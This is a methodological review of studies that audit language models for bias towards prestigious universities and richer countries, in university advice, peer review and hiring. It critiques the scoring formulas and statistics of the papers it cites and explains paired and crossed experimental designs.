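These figures go out of date quickly. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of international students rose by 72 per cent in the United Kingdom and fell slightly in the United States. New international enrolments in the United States then dropped by 17.7 per cent in 2025/26 (Nair, 2026, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*), though the total that year was still 1.1 million (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*). An auditor should not simply replace the UNESCO figure with this total, because the two come from different surveys and the UNESCO one leaves out exchange students and short courses.

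A ratio of 1 against student numbers, meaning that a model recommends universities in proportion to where students go, doesn't show that its advice is good. Students go to places where they have heard of the universities, speak the language and can get a visa. A model that matched their choices perfectly would also leave out any universities they had overlooked.

### A geographic score based on coverage

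*Where Should I Study?* does not report such ratios. It proposes two scores, but neither measures the skew in its headline figure.

The Geographic Representation Score is calculated for one country at a time. Let N be the number of ranked universities in the country and n the number of them that the model named at least once. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Coverage is n ÷ N.
2. The country's size is N ÷ 1,503, its share of the ranking.
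3. Scaled coverage is coverage ÷ size, with a maximum of 1.
4. Standing is the average national rank of the universities recommended in that country, on a scale from 1 for the country's best to 0 for its lowest. A university named often counts for more.
5. The score is the square root of scaled coverage × standing.

For Gemma and the United States, n is 21 and N is 197. Coverage is 0.107, size is 0.131, and scaled coverage is 0.81. Standing is 0.97, so the score is √(0.81 × 0.97), or 0.89.

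A country's share of the recommendations does not affect its score. How often a model names each university matters only in step 4, as a weight within the country. If Gemma had named the same American universities in the same proportions but a hundredth as often, the United States would still have scored 0.89. According to the paper, a value above 1 in step 3 indicates over-representation, but the maximum of 1 then removes every such value.

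Step 3 also divides by the size of the country a second time, since coverage is already a share of the country's universities. As a result, the number of universities a model has to name for full marks in that step is N² ÷ 1,503, rounded up:

| Country | Ranked universities | Needed for full scaled coverage | Named by Gemma | Gemma's score | Llama's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 197 | 26 | 21 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
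| United Kingdom | 90 | 6 | 22 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| India | 46 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 30 | 1 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| South Africa | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

Gemma, whose lists lean heavily towards the United States and the United Kingdom, gets a higher scaled coverage score for South Africa than for the United States. One mention of one university is enough for a full score in any country with 38 or fewer ranked universities. A model that named only the most famous university in each country would get a full score for all of these countries, but only 0.43 for the United Kingdom and 0.20 for the United States. It would appear biased against those two countries, and its complete reliance on prestige would count in its favour.

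Gemma and Mistral scored 0 for India because they named no Indian university. Llama named one of the 46, which gives a scaled coverage of 0.71, but the standing was 0, presumably because that university was at or near the bottom of the Indian list. Calculating the score involves multiplying coverage by standing, so Llama also scored 0. If Llama had named India's top university instead, the score would have been 0.84. The paper describes India as completely invisible to all three models, which is not quite right for Llama, although one university out of 46 is a very poor result.

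The paper also has too little evidence for its conclusion about Nigeria. Llama named both of the country's ranked universities but scored only 0.08 for standing, and the paper concludes that the model cannot reliably name a good university there. The list had only two Nigerian universities, and both were new to the ranking that year.

Coverage is still worth reporting because it shows whether a model ever mentions a country's universities, but it needs to appear next to the share of recommendations, since the two can differ widely. Llama's 121 ranked American and British universities were only a quarter of the 481 different names it produced, yet at least 52 per cent of its recommendations went to those countries. It named many universities elsewhere but must have named most of them rarely.

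### A student score made up mostly of prestige

The second score, the Demographic Representation Score, is supposed to measure how well a recommendation suits the student. It is an average of three parts, to which the researchers give equal weight:

student score = (accessibility + reputation + academic match) ÷ 3

Reputation is the prestige scale described above. Academic match is the number of subject areas that the student's interests and the recommended programme share, divided by the number that appear in either. The basic request mentions no interests, so it is unclear what the researchers matched the programmes with.

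Accessibility is e^(−λd), where d is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country. It equals 1 at zero distance and shrinks towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant λ sets how fast it shrinks, and it depends on the student's economic class:

| Distance | High class (λ = 0.0001) | Moderate class (λ = 0.0005) | Low class (λ = 0.001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
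| 1,000 km | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 km | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 7,000 km | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 12,000 km | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

The researchers chose these constants to give more than 0.7 for high-class students within 3,000 km, 0.2 to 0.6 for moderate-class students at 6,000 to 8,000 km, and less than 0.2 for low-class students beyond 12,000 km. The constants meet the first and third targets, but a moderate-class student at 7,000 km gets only 0.03, far below the 0.2 minimum. To meet the second target, λ would have to be between about 0.00009 and 0.0002.

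At least one of the published results does not fit the formula. No two capitals can be much more than 20,000 km apart, which is half the distance around the Earth. With λ = 0.0001, accessibility can't fall below e^(−2), or about 0.135, but the reported average for Gemma's recommendations to high-class students is 0.125. Perhaps the researchers used one value of λ for everyone, because Gemma's averages for the three classes are close (0.125, 0.132 and 0.144). Either way, the accessibility figures are not reliable enough to show whether poorer students got advice that was easier to act on.

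Even with the right constants, distance would be a weak measure of what a student can afford. It has some bearing on where students go, as the Latin American figures suggest, but so do language and old colonial ties. The formula also gives a low-class British student an accessibility of 1 for every university in the United Kingdom. Yearly fees for home students on bachelor's programmes in England average $13,135, compared with an average of $3,186 across the countries with data (OECD, 2025). Loans cover the fees for most home students, but financial barriers remain.

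The overall scores have a more basic problem. For Gemma and Mistral, the reported score is the average of accessibility and reputation, with academic match left out. For Llama, the main results table adds the same two parts but divides by three, which gives 0.39, while a later table divides by two and gives 0.58. Putting all three models on the same footing changes their order:

| Model | Score in the main table | Average of two parts | Average of all three parts |
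| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.60–0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54–0.55 |

The last column gives ranges because the paper reports academic match by gender and by class, and the two breakdowns have different averages. Mistral looks best in the main table, but Llama comes first when the same breakdown is used for every model, whether that is gender or class.

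The main difficulty for studying prestige bias is that reputation counts as a benefit. In the two-part version, it supplies 73 to 82 per cent of each model's score, so a model can do well by recommending famous universities to everybody. When the researchers asked for universities within reach of home, all three scores fell by a fifth to two-fifths, mostly because the models named less prestigious universities. Llama and Gemma recommended universities closer to home, as the student had asked, and received lower scores for doing so.

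The separate parts are more useful than the total. For example, the fall in reputation between high-class and low-class students does not depend on λ or on how the researchers combined the parts.

### A comparison with employees, cited as one about recommendations

Discussions of university advice sometimes cite a much larger gap. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* states that 72.45 per cent of models' suggestions favour top-ranked institutions, which account for 8.56 per cent of real enrolment. The numbers come from Ranjan and Gupta (2024), *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, but that study did not involve suggestions to students or enrolment.

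Ranjan and Gupta asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent employees of Microsoft, Meta and Google. A typical prompt was for a brief persona of a software engineer at Microsoft, including gender and university. The prompts covered six jobs, from software engineer and product manager up to vice-president, and each model produced 144 personas. They counted how often Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Harvard appeared, and compared the result with the profiles of people listed on LinkedIn as holding those jobs. The models neither recommended a university nor judged anyone, so this is not an advice task, and not really an evaluation task either.

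The 72.45 per cent is the average of the figures for GPT-3.5 (116.67 per cent), Claude (72.92 per cent) and Gemini (27.78 per cent). Ranjan and Gupta calculated these by dividing the number of times the four universities appeared by the number of personas. One persona could have a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate from these universities, so the figures are not shares of personas. For GPT-3.5, the universities appeared 168 times in 144 personas. If no persona had more than three degrees, the proportion with at least one from these universities could be anything from 39 to 100 per cent.

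The baseline has problems too. Each model's personas were split equally between junior, middle and senior jobs, but real companies employ far more software engineers than vice-presidents. The four universities' combined share on LinkedIn was 6.96 per cent at the junior level, 16.58 at the middle level and 22.87 at the senior level. Weighting the levels equally, to match the personas, raises the baseline from 8.56 to about 15.5 per cent and lowers the ratio from 8.5 to 4.7. However, the paper also reports a LinkedIn share for each of the four universities, and these add up to only 6.3 per cent, which would raise the ratio to 11.5. The paper does not explain why this total differs from 8.56 per cent.

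It also mentions no filter for location, so the LinkedIn counts probably include staff in offices around the world, who would be less likely to have studied at four American universities. The models' answers may have been based on staff at headquarters.

A gap probably remains after these corrections, at least for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Gemini's gap is much smaller, and for senior jobs its figure was 31.25 per cent, against 22.87 per cent on LinkedIn. The study therefore gives some evidence that older models associated good technology jobs with a few famous universities. It can't show a preference for a country, because the researchers counted only four universities, all of them American.

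## Isolating prestige by comparing universities in one country

To separate prestige from country, a researcher can ask a model to score two copies of one document, such as a job application or a research paper, that differ only in the name of the university. If both universities are in the same country, neither the document nor the country can explain a consistent difference between the scores. Comparing the model's lists of universities with any baseline cannot separate the two biases, because the universities on those lists differ in prestige, country and many other ways.

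The idea comes from research on hiring discrimination. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes the classic example, a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names.

An employer who gets the same résumé under two names will notice. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) explains that studies varying the name on a résumé therefore usually show each version to a different person. Differences between the people then get mixed up with the effect of the name, so the researcher needs many employers to average them out.

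A language model doesn't remember earlier requests unless the software around it supplies them. When a researcher's program sends each request separately, the model can judge the same paper thousands of times without recognising it from an earlier request. With that many repeats, even a small effect shows up in the average.

### Harvard and Bridgewater State

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, applied this method to peer review, in which editors and outside experts judge a paper before a journal publishes it. They paired American universities in the same state: Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away in Massachusetts, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, about 90 miles away in California.

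The team took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, on subjects including statistics, microbiology and political science. They combined each paper with 40 invented author names and the four universities to make 1,600 versions. GPT-4o-mini answered five separate prompts about every version, 50 times each. As an editor, it scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, it gave another score, wrote comments and recommended for or against rejection. Including 500 anonymous runs for each prompt, this produced 402,500 responses. The university appeared in one line of the prompt, after the author's name.

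Removing the real authors' names from the papers was not enough to hide their identities. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, although it had no internet access and the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. That data probably included the titles and names from earlier drafts and press coverage. A model that recognises a paper may also know where its authors really work, which could weaken or distort the effect of the false affiliation. Howell and colleagues therefore altered the titles and abstracts and checked that the model could no longer identify anyone.

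### How much the name changed

Editors' scores were about 1.0 per cent lower for the two less prestigious universities, averaging 81.7 out of 100 instead of 82.5. Reviewers' scores were about 0.6 per cent lower, averaging 72.0 instead of 72.4.

Howell and colleagues describe recommendations to reject as rising from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent. The first figure is the average for all responses, and the second adds the estimated effect to it. The actual rates were 6.4 per cent for Harvard and Stanford and 6.9 per cent for the other two universities. Either way, the less famous name led to about one extra recommendation to reject in every 200 reviews.

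That average hides a large difference between subjects:

| Papers | Editor's score | Reviewer's score | Advice to reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical sciences (4) | −0.5% | −0.5% | no change |
| Biological sciences (3) | −1.1% | −1.1% | +1.6 points |
| Social sciences (3) | −1.7% | −0.1% | no change |

The average rise of 0.5 points comes entirely from three of the ten papers, all in biology, where the rise was 1.6 points. The evidence on rejection therefore rests on those three papers. Decisions to reject without review also occurred only in biology. They made up 10 per cent of the total for every university, so the model probably rejected one paper nearly every time, and affiliation could not have changed much.

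These effects are small, but they may be larger for weaker work. All ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to be at least as large for unpublished papers.

The comparison with anonymous copies suggests that the gap is more a bonus for Harvard and Stanford than a penalty for the others. Adding a name and a famous university raised the editor's score by 1.3 per cent, while adding a name and a less famous university raised it by about 0.3 per cent. But this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one between universities. Of the 500 anonymous reviews, 41 (8.2 per cent) recommended rejection, compared with 6.7 per cent for named authors, and the difference is not statistically significant in a simple test. The paper's headline finding, that revealing identities cut rejection advice by about a quarter,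 is therefore less certain than its findings about prestige.

### Correcting for many tests

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the name had no effect. A single test has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and more tests raise that risk. Howell and colleagues split their results by subject and author group, which gave them 65 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^65, or about 96 per cent.

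They dealt with this by using the Holm correction, which works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 65, the next with 0.05 ÷ 64, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is too large. That result and all those after it fail.

The reviewer's penalty for biology papers shows how strict this correction is. Its p-value of 0.00098 is far below 0.05, the usual threshold for a single test. But it is the seventh smallest of the 65 p-values, so it has to be below 0.05 ÷ 59, or about 0.00085, and it narrowly misses that threshold.

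The editor's penalty remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons in all three groups of subjects, and the reviewer's penalty does in the physical sciences. These are the firmest results on prestige. None of the effects on rejection advice in the table remains significant after the correction. The average rise across all ten papers has a p-value of 0.045, which would not be significant even after correcting for just the five prompts.

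One result on rejection did survive, in a separate set of 20 tests. The effect of prestige differed between women and men by 1.6 percentage points. Half the invented authors were women and the average effect was 0.5 points, so the less famous universities must have raised rejection advice by about 1.3 points for women and lowered it by about 0.3 points for men. This result also depends almost entirely on the three biology papers, because rejection advice barely changed for the rest.

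### Invented CVs

To see what a model associates with each university, Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, invent 8,000 academic CVs for the same names, subjects and universities. The academics it placed at Harvard and Stanford had 39 publications on average, compared with 15 at the other two. Those at Harvard and Stanford were also far more likely to have tenure (a permanent post), although tenure is actually more common at American universities that do less research.

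The gap in publications is weak evidence about the model's own associations, because the prompt stated each university's level of prestige and asked for a realistic career. The reversal is stronger evidence, because the prompt didn't say that tenure should go with prestige. The model seems to have treated prestige as a sign of success in general, even where the opposite is true. GPT-4o-mini may make the same mistake when it scores papers, but the CVs can't show this because a different model wrote them.

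### More papers and more models

Howell and colleagues cite two related audits, which found a similar preference with other models but did not hold the country constant.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, used 330 economics papers to test four models for bias. Each model rated each paper on a six-point scale, once with the paper anonymous and once with it attributed to each of six universities. The MIT name had a substantial effect on GPT-4o-mini, which rated papers 0.22 points higher when they were attributed to MIT than when they were anonymous. That is about three-quarters of the difference between its ratings of papers from the 25 best-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th.

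All four models rated papers from MIT and Harvard higher than anonymous ones. GPT-4o-mini rated papers from the University of Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Chulalongkorn University in Thailand about the same as anonymous ones, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 rated those from Chulalongkorn lower. Because the audit included no lesser-known American or British university, its results cannot show whether MIT benefited from its fame or from being in the United States.

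*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. For the accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini preferred the highly ranked university in 15.3 per cent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 6.2 per cent. It rated the two equally in the rest. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities.

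These totals mix prestige with country. Four of the lower-ranked universities are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, while the highly ranked ones are in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and China. The authors' names also matched the country.

Each university's win rate helps a little to isolate prestige. With GPT-4o-mini, MIT won 18.8 per cent of its comparisons and Texas A&M University–Kingsville won 6.8 per cent. In Germany, the Technical University of Munich won 16.5 per cent and Rostock 9.5 per cent. However, MIT was never compared with Kingsville, nor Munich with Rostock. MIT's opponents were the lower-ranked universities, half of them in poorer countries, and Kingsville's were the highly ranked ones. A preference for richer countries could therefore explain some of MIT's lead.

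Comparing the lower-ranked universities with each other is fairer, since they all faced the same opponents. Savannah State University, in the US state of Georgia, came last in five of the nine models, behind universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, so a preference for American universities can't fully explain the ratings. But Savannah State is a historically Black university, and the models may have responded to that as well as to its low rank.

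Some of the written reviews mention the affiliation. The model QwQ-32B wrote that the authors' affiliation with Carnegie Mellon was "a good sign", and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote that a paper from the University of Lagos might have suffered from a lack of resources.

Identical ratings can also hide a preference. Ministral 8B gave the accepted papers the same whole-number rating in 94 per cent of comparisons. Macharla Vasu and colleagues then averaged all possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. On this finer measure, the highly ranked universities received the higher rating 68.6 per cent of the time and the lower rating 26.6 per cent. Such small differences may matter more in university advice, because asking for only three names exaggerates them.

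### University names in hiring

Hiring audits provide weaker evidence on prestige. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score from 1 to 10 how well résumés fitted jobs in 40 occupations. They varied the college on each résumé across four groups of American colleges: Ivy League universities such as Harvard, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges such as Eastern Michigan University.

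The college affected scores more often than gender or race did. In most model families the problem shrank in newer versions, but in Llama it grew from 20 per cent of occupations in version 3 to 40 per cent in version 3.1.

These percentages count any effect of the college, including a preference for the less prestigious one. The paper's detailed estimates compare only women's colleges and historically Black colleges with the Ivy League. They leave out the lesser-known colleges, which would give the clearest test of prestige. For Llama 3.1, every average effect listed is under 0.04 points on the ten-point scale, and historically Black colleges scored slightly higher than the Ivy League in two of three groups of occupations. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o show almost no effect. The audit therefore shows that some models react to the college on a résumé, but not that they generally prefer a famous one.

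*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,000 invented cases from ten fields. Signs of authority or the wording of a case were two to three times as likely to sway the models as demographic details were. This supports checking for more than race and gender, but it doesn't show how much a university's name affects a job application.

### Whether newer models show the gap

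The most recent direct comparison comes from *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*. As part of an experiment that also varied country, four models scored applicants for scholarships, jobs, loans and other funding from 0 to 10. Two of the universities were MIT and Framingham State University, both in Massachusetts:

| Model | MIT | Framingham State | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
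| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.41 | 7.01 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.58 | 7.30 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.66 | 7.38 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.39 | 8.18 | 0.21 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, is the newest of the four and has the largest gap. The paper gives no margin of error for this pair, but its margins for other comparisons imply about 0.2 points for Haiku, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For the other three models, the gap is about as large as the margin.

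At least one small model still showed the preference in late 2025, but the near-zero results for GPT-4o in hiring show that it isn't present in every model and task. The largest models of 2026 may behave differently, and these comparisons give no reliable way to predict how.

### The limits of a pair

Even a well-matched pair differs in more than prestige. Harvard and Stanford are private, highly selective and do a lot of research, while Bridgewater State and Stanislaus are public and much less selective. The latter two names also appear less often in the text that models learn from. A gap shows that the name matters, but a model could be responding to any of these differences rather than prestige.

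Comparing universities within one country also makes it impossible to measure the country's effect. If a model favoured Harvard over Bridgewater State by 1 per cent and every American university over every Malaysian one by 10 per cent, Howell and colleagues' experiment would detect only the first preference. A gap between two American universities does not show how large the gap would be between a famous and a little-known university in India.

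All of these results come from evaluation tasks, where the university is a minor detail. A student asking for advice wants an opinion of the university itself, so its reputation may affect the answer much more. To test this, an auditor could describe two universities in the same country, giving both the same fees, completion rates and graduate earnings, ask the model which it would recommend, and then swap the names.

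## Separating prestige from country by testing every combination

Comparing universities from one country can show whether a model prefers famous names, but not whether it prefers certain countries. To measure both, a researcher can take four universities, one famous and one little-known in each of two countries, and ask the model to score the same application under each name. This is a crossed design, which tests every combination of two factors.

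Let a, b, c and d stand for the four average scores:

| | Richer country | Poorer country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Famous university | a | b |
| Little-known university | c | d |

The researcher then calculates:

prestige effect = [(a + b) − (c + d)] ÷ 2

country effect = [(a + c) − (b + d)] ÷ 2

interaction = (a − b) − (c − d)

The prestige effect is the average score of the famous universities minus the average score of the little-known ones. Each average includes one university from each country, so a general preference for the richer country raises both averages equally and cancels out. The country effect is the richer country's average score minus the poorer country's, and prestige cancels out in the same way. The interaction is the country gap among famous universities minus the country gap among little-known ones.

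Suppose the scores are a = 8, b = 7, c = 6 and d = 5. The prestige effect is 2 and the country effect is 1. The interaction is 0 because the richer country leads by one point among both famous and little-known universities. If d were 6 instead, the richer country would still lead by one point among famous universities but would have no lead among little-known ones. The interaction would then be 1, and the country effect would drop to 0.5, the average of the two leads. When the interaction is large, the average effects can mislead because they may not match the gap in either group.

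The cancelling also depends on how closely the universities in the two countries match in prestige. If the famous university in the richer country is much more famous than the one in the poorer country, some of the prestige difference is counted as part of the country effect.

### MIT, UNAM, Framingham State and Guayaquil

The most direct test of prestige against country is in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, by Maikel Leyva-Vázquez and Florentin Smarandache. It uses two famous universities, MIT and the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), and two less prestigious ones, Framingham State and the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador.

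The earlier comparison of MIT with Framingham State comes from this experiment, an evaluation task in which four models scored applicants from 0 to 10. The 30 scenarios covered scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and development projects, with six of each. The applicants' credentials stayed the same. Each university appeared with three applicant names (John Smith, Juan Carlos Rodriguez and Omar Al-Hassan), so the experiment took 4 × 3 × 30 × 4 = 1,440 calls to the models, or 360 for each university. The average scores were:

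| | United States | Latin America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High prestige | MIT 7.758 | UNAM 7.525 |
| Low prestige | Framingham State 7.467 | Guayaquil 7.447 |

The formulas give a prestige effect of +0.185 and a country effect of +0.126. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly the range of values that fit the data, are 0.093 to 0.275 for prestige and 0.037 to 0.218 for country. Neither interval includes zero, so Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that both effects exist. They also conclude that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country. Both effects are small on a ten-point scale, but they could decide between nearly equal applicants.

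### Two very different country gaps

The country effect of 0.126 is the average of a gap of 0.233 between MIT and UNAM and a gap of only 0.020 between Framingham State and Guayaquil. The same pattern appears in every model:

| Model | MIT minus UNAM | Framingham State minus Guayaquil | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.178 | −0.133 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.167 | 0.022 | 0.145 |
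| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.278 | 0.133 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 | 0.056 | 0.256 |
| All four | 0.233 | 0.020 | 0.213 |

Haiku's country effect is close to zero (0.022) only because two opposite gaps nearly cancel. It scored MIT above UNAM, but it also scored Guayaquil above Framingham State.

The paper does not report this interaction. Its margin of error should be about 0.18, twice that of the main effects, because calculating a main effect involves dividing by two and calculating the interaction does not. The interaction therefore probably lies between 0.03 and 0.4. The estimate is larger than either main effect, but the evidence for an interaction is not strong.

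The "country effect" may be mostly a remaining difference in prestige, because MIT is more famous than UNAM. MIT is usually at or near the top of the QS ranking, while the paper puts UNAM somewhere between 100th and 200th. In another experiment, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache place universities ranked 101st to 400th a full tier below the top 100. This explanation is simpler than the other possible reading, that models care about the country only when the university is famous.

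Framingham State and Guayaquil are a better match because QS ranks neither. The gap between them is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 0.13, so a modest preference for either country is still possible. Two unranked universities may also differ a good deal in how well known they are.

A bonus for MIT alone could explain most of the results. If the models added 0.28 points for MIT and treated the other three universities identically, the formulas would give a prestige effect of 0.14, a country effect of 0.14 and an interaction of 0.28. The actual figures are 0.185, 0.126 and 0.213, which differ from those values by less than the margins of error. A reaction to one university's name can therefore look like both a preference for prestige and a preference for a country. Replacing MIT with an American university of about UNAM's rank would help test this explanation. If the country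 gap among the famous universities then disappeared, the original gap was probably due to MIT's extra fame.

Another problem is that UNAM and Guayaquil, on the poorer side of the table, are in different countries, so the gap of 0.078 between them could reflect a preference for Mexico over Ecuador as well as for the more prestigious university.

### Whether prestige matters more than country

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache treat the comparison between UNAM and Framingham State as the critical test. UNAM should score higher if a model's scores depend mainly on prestige, and Framingham State should score higher if they depend mainly on country. UNAM scored 0.058 points higher overall, but the interval runs from −0.072 to 0.186, so either university could be ahead. Haiku scored UNAM 0.222 points higher. The other three models scored the two universities almost equally, with gaps between −0.033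 and 0.044.

This comparison also tests whether prestige matters more than country. The prestige effect minus the country effect equals b − c, which is UNAM's score minus Framingham State's. That difference is 0.058, or 0.185 − 0.126 apart from rounding. Its interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that the prestige effect is larger, and the 1.5 ratio between the two effects is very uncertain.

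The experiment is evidence against the idea that models respond only to the country. If they did, the prestige effect would be about zero, and MIT would not have outscored Framingham State in all four models.

### Scholarships and the other tasks

The scholarship scenarios, in which the model judges applicants for graduate study, are the closest to university advice. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero there:

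| Task | Prestige effect (95% interval) | Country effect (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scholarships | +0.160 (−0.021 to 0.340) | +0.090 (−0.090 to 0.271) |
| Research jobs | +0.160 (0.035 to 0.292) | +0.187 (0.062 to 0.312) |
| Business loans | +0.278 (0.076 to 0.479) | +0.264 (0.062 to 0.465) |
| Health research grants | +0.125 (−0.076 to 0.326) | +0.097 (−0.104 to 0.299) |
| Development projects | +0.201 (0.028 to 0.375) | −0.007 (−0.181 to 0.167) |

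The scholarship data would fit a real prestige effect of 0.3 points or no effect, so they do not show that models ignore prestige when judging students. The estimated prestige effect is the same as for research jobs, but the scores varied more, and each task had only 72 replies per university. The table also contains ten tests, and by a rough calculation, only the country effect for research jobs would survive the Holm correction for multiple comparisons.

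### Four tiers and two journals

The tier experiment used another 1,440 calls to compare MIT (7.761) with the University of Chile (7.572), the National University of Colombia (7.583) and Guayaquil (7.464). Almost two-thirds of the drop from MIT to Guayaquil comes between MIT and Chile, where the country changes as well as the rank. The Colombian university scored slightly higher than the Chilean one, despite being a tier below it. A bonus for MIT would explain this pattern at least as well as a steady response to rank.

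In the journal experiment, each applicant came from MIT or Guayaquil and had published either in *Nature* or in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a little-known open-access journal. Publishing in *Nature* raised the score by 1.937 points on average, while coming from MIT raised it by 0.341. The gap between MIT and Guayaquil was 0.53 points for applicants with the little-known journal and only 0.15 for those with *Nature*. The models may rely less on a university's name when they have stronger evidence about the applicant. Alternatively, as the paper acknowledges, MIT applicants with a *Nature* paper may have had little room left to score higher. Because the two universities are in different countries, this experiment can't separate prestige from country.

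Leyva-Vázquez is editor-in-chief of the lesser journal, which also published an earlier Spanish version of the work. The paper discloses this, says the co-editor handled that version, and argues that the results are unflattering to the journal. Leyva-Vázquez also lists the University of Guayaquil as an affiliation, which the conflict-of-interest statement does not mention. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check the results.

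### One university in each cell

The experiment's most serious limitation is that each cell of the table contains only one university. MIT's average is fairly precise because it is based on 360 replies, but it may not represent famous American universities in general. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the scenarios, so the intervals indicate how much the results might change with different scenarios, but not with different universities.

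Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl imagine a researcher testing whether people with longer first names seem more intelligent by showing some readers an essay by "Fred" and others the same essay by "Mirajoul". The result would not be convincing evidence about name length, because the names differ in many other ways. Wells and Windschitl argue that such an experiment has an effective sample of one, however many people take part.

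They also describe research on child witnesses. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and others found that jurors believed children more. Most of these studies used one child and one adult. A later study had mock jurors rate 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and found that witnesses of the same age differed from one another far more than the age groups did. The earlier studies had mostly measured whether one particular child was more convincing than one particular adult.

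### Experiments on human judges

Researchers have run similar experiments on people, often with many universities in each group. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate one abstract each. The abstract's author worked at a famous American university, a lesser-known American university or a lesser-known one outside the United States, for example in southern Europe, Latin America or Africa. The nine famous universities included Harvard, Stanford and MIT.

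Nielsen and colleagues tested three of the four combinations: famous American universities, lesser-known American universities, and lesser-known universities elsewhere. Comparing the two American groups measures prestige, and comparing the two lesser-known groups measures country. The lesser-known universities were roughly matched on how often their papers in the field were among the most cited, and none was in the top 100 of three general rankings, so MIT's fame can't affect the country comparison. But without famous universities outside the United States, the experiment can't measure whether the effect of prestige depends on country.

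The scientists rated the abstracts on a scale from 4 to 20. Across all fields, the 99 per cent intervals for both the prestige gap and the country gap lay between −0.26 and +0.28 points. Of 36 comparisons within individual fields, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. In one of these two, political scientists were less willing to choose an abstract for a conference when its author worked at a famous university, which is the opposite of a bias towards prestige.

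These results do not show that people are less biased than language models. A gap of 0.28 points is 1.75 per cent of the scientists' 16-point range, and the models' prestige effect of 0.185 is 1.85 per cent of theirs, so the human study could have missed an effect nearly as large as the models'. Only about 7 per cent of the scientists invited took part, and their ratings had no real consequences. Nielsen and colleagues also cite an experiment at a real computer-science conference, where reviewers who could see a paper's authors were more likely than those who could not to accept papers from top-ranked universities.

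Hiring experiments can measure what employers do. For *Why Do Skilled Immigrants Struggle in the Labor Market?*, Oreopoulos (2011) sent 12,910 invented CVs to employers in Toronto and Montreal, varying the country of the applicant's degree and whether the university was in the QS top 200. Among applicants with Chinese, Indian or Pakistani names and Canadian work experience, employers asked 11.3 per cent of those with Canadian degrees and 11.0 per cent of those with foreign degrees to get in touch.

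A top-200 university raised the callback rate by 1.5 percentage points for the Canadian degrees and by 0.8 points for the foreign ones. The margins of error are about 2.5 and 3 points, so neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 0.7 points with a margin of about 4, so even an experiment with thousands of CVs provides little information about it.

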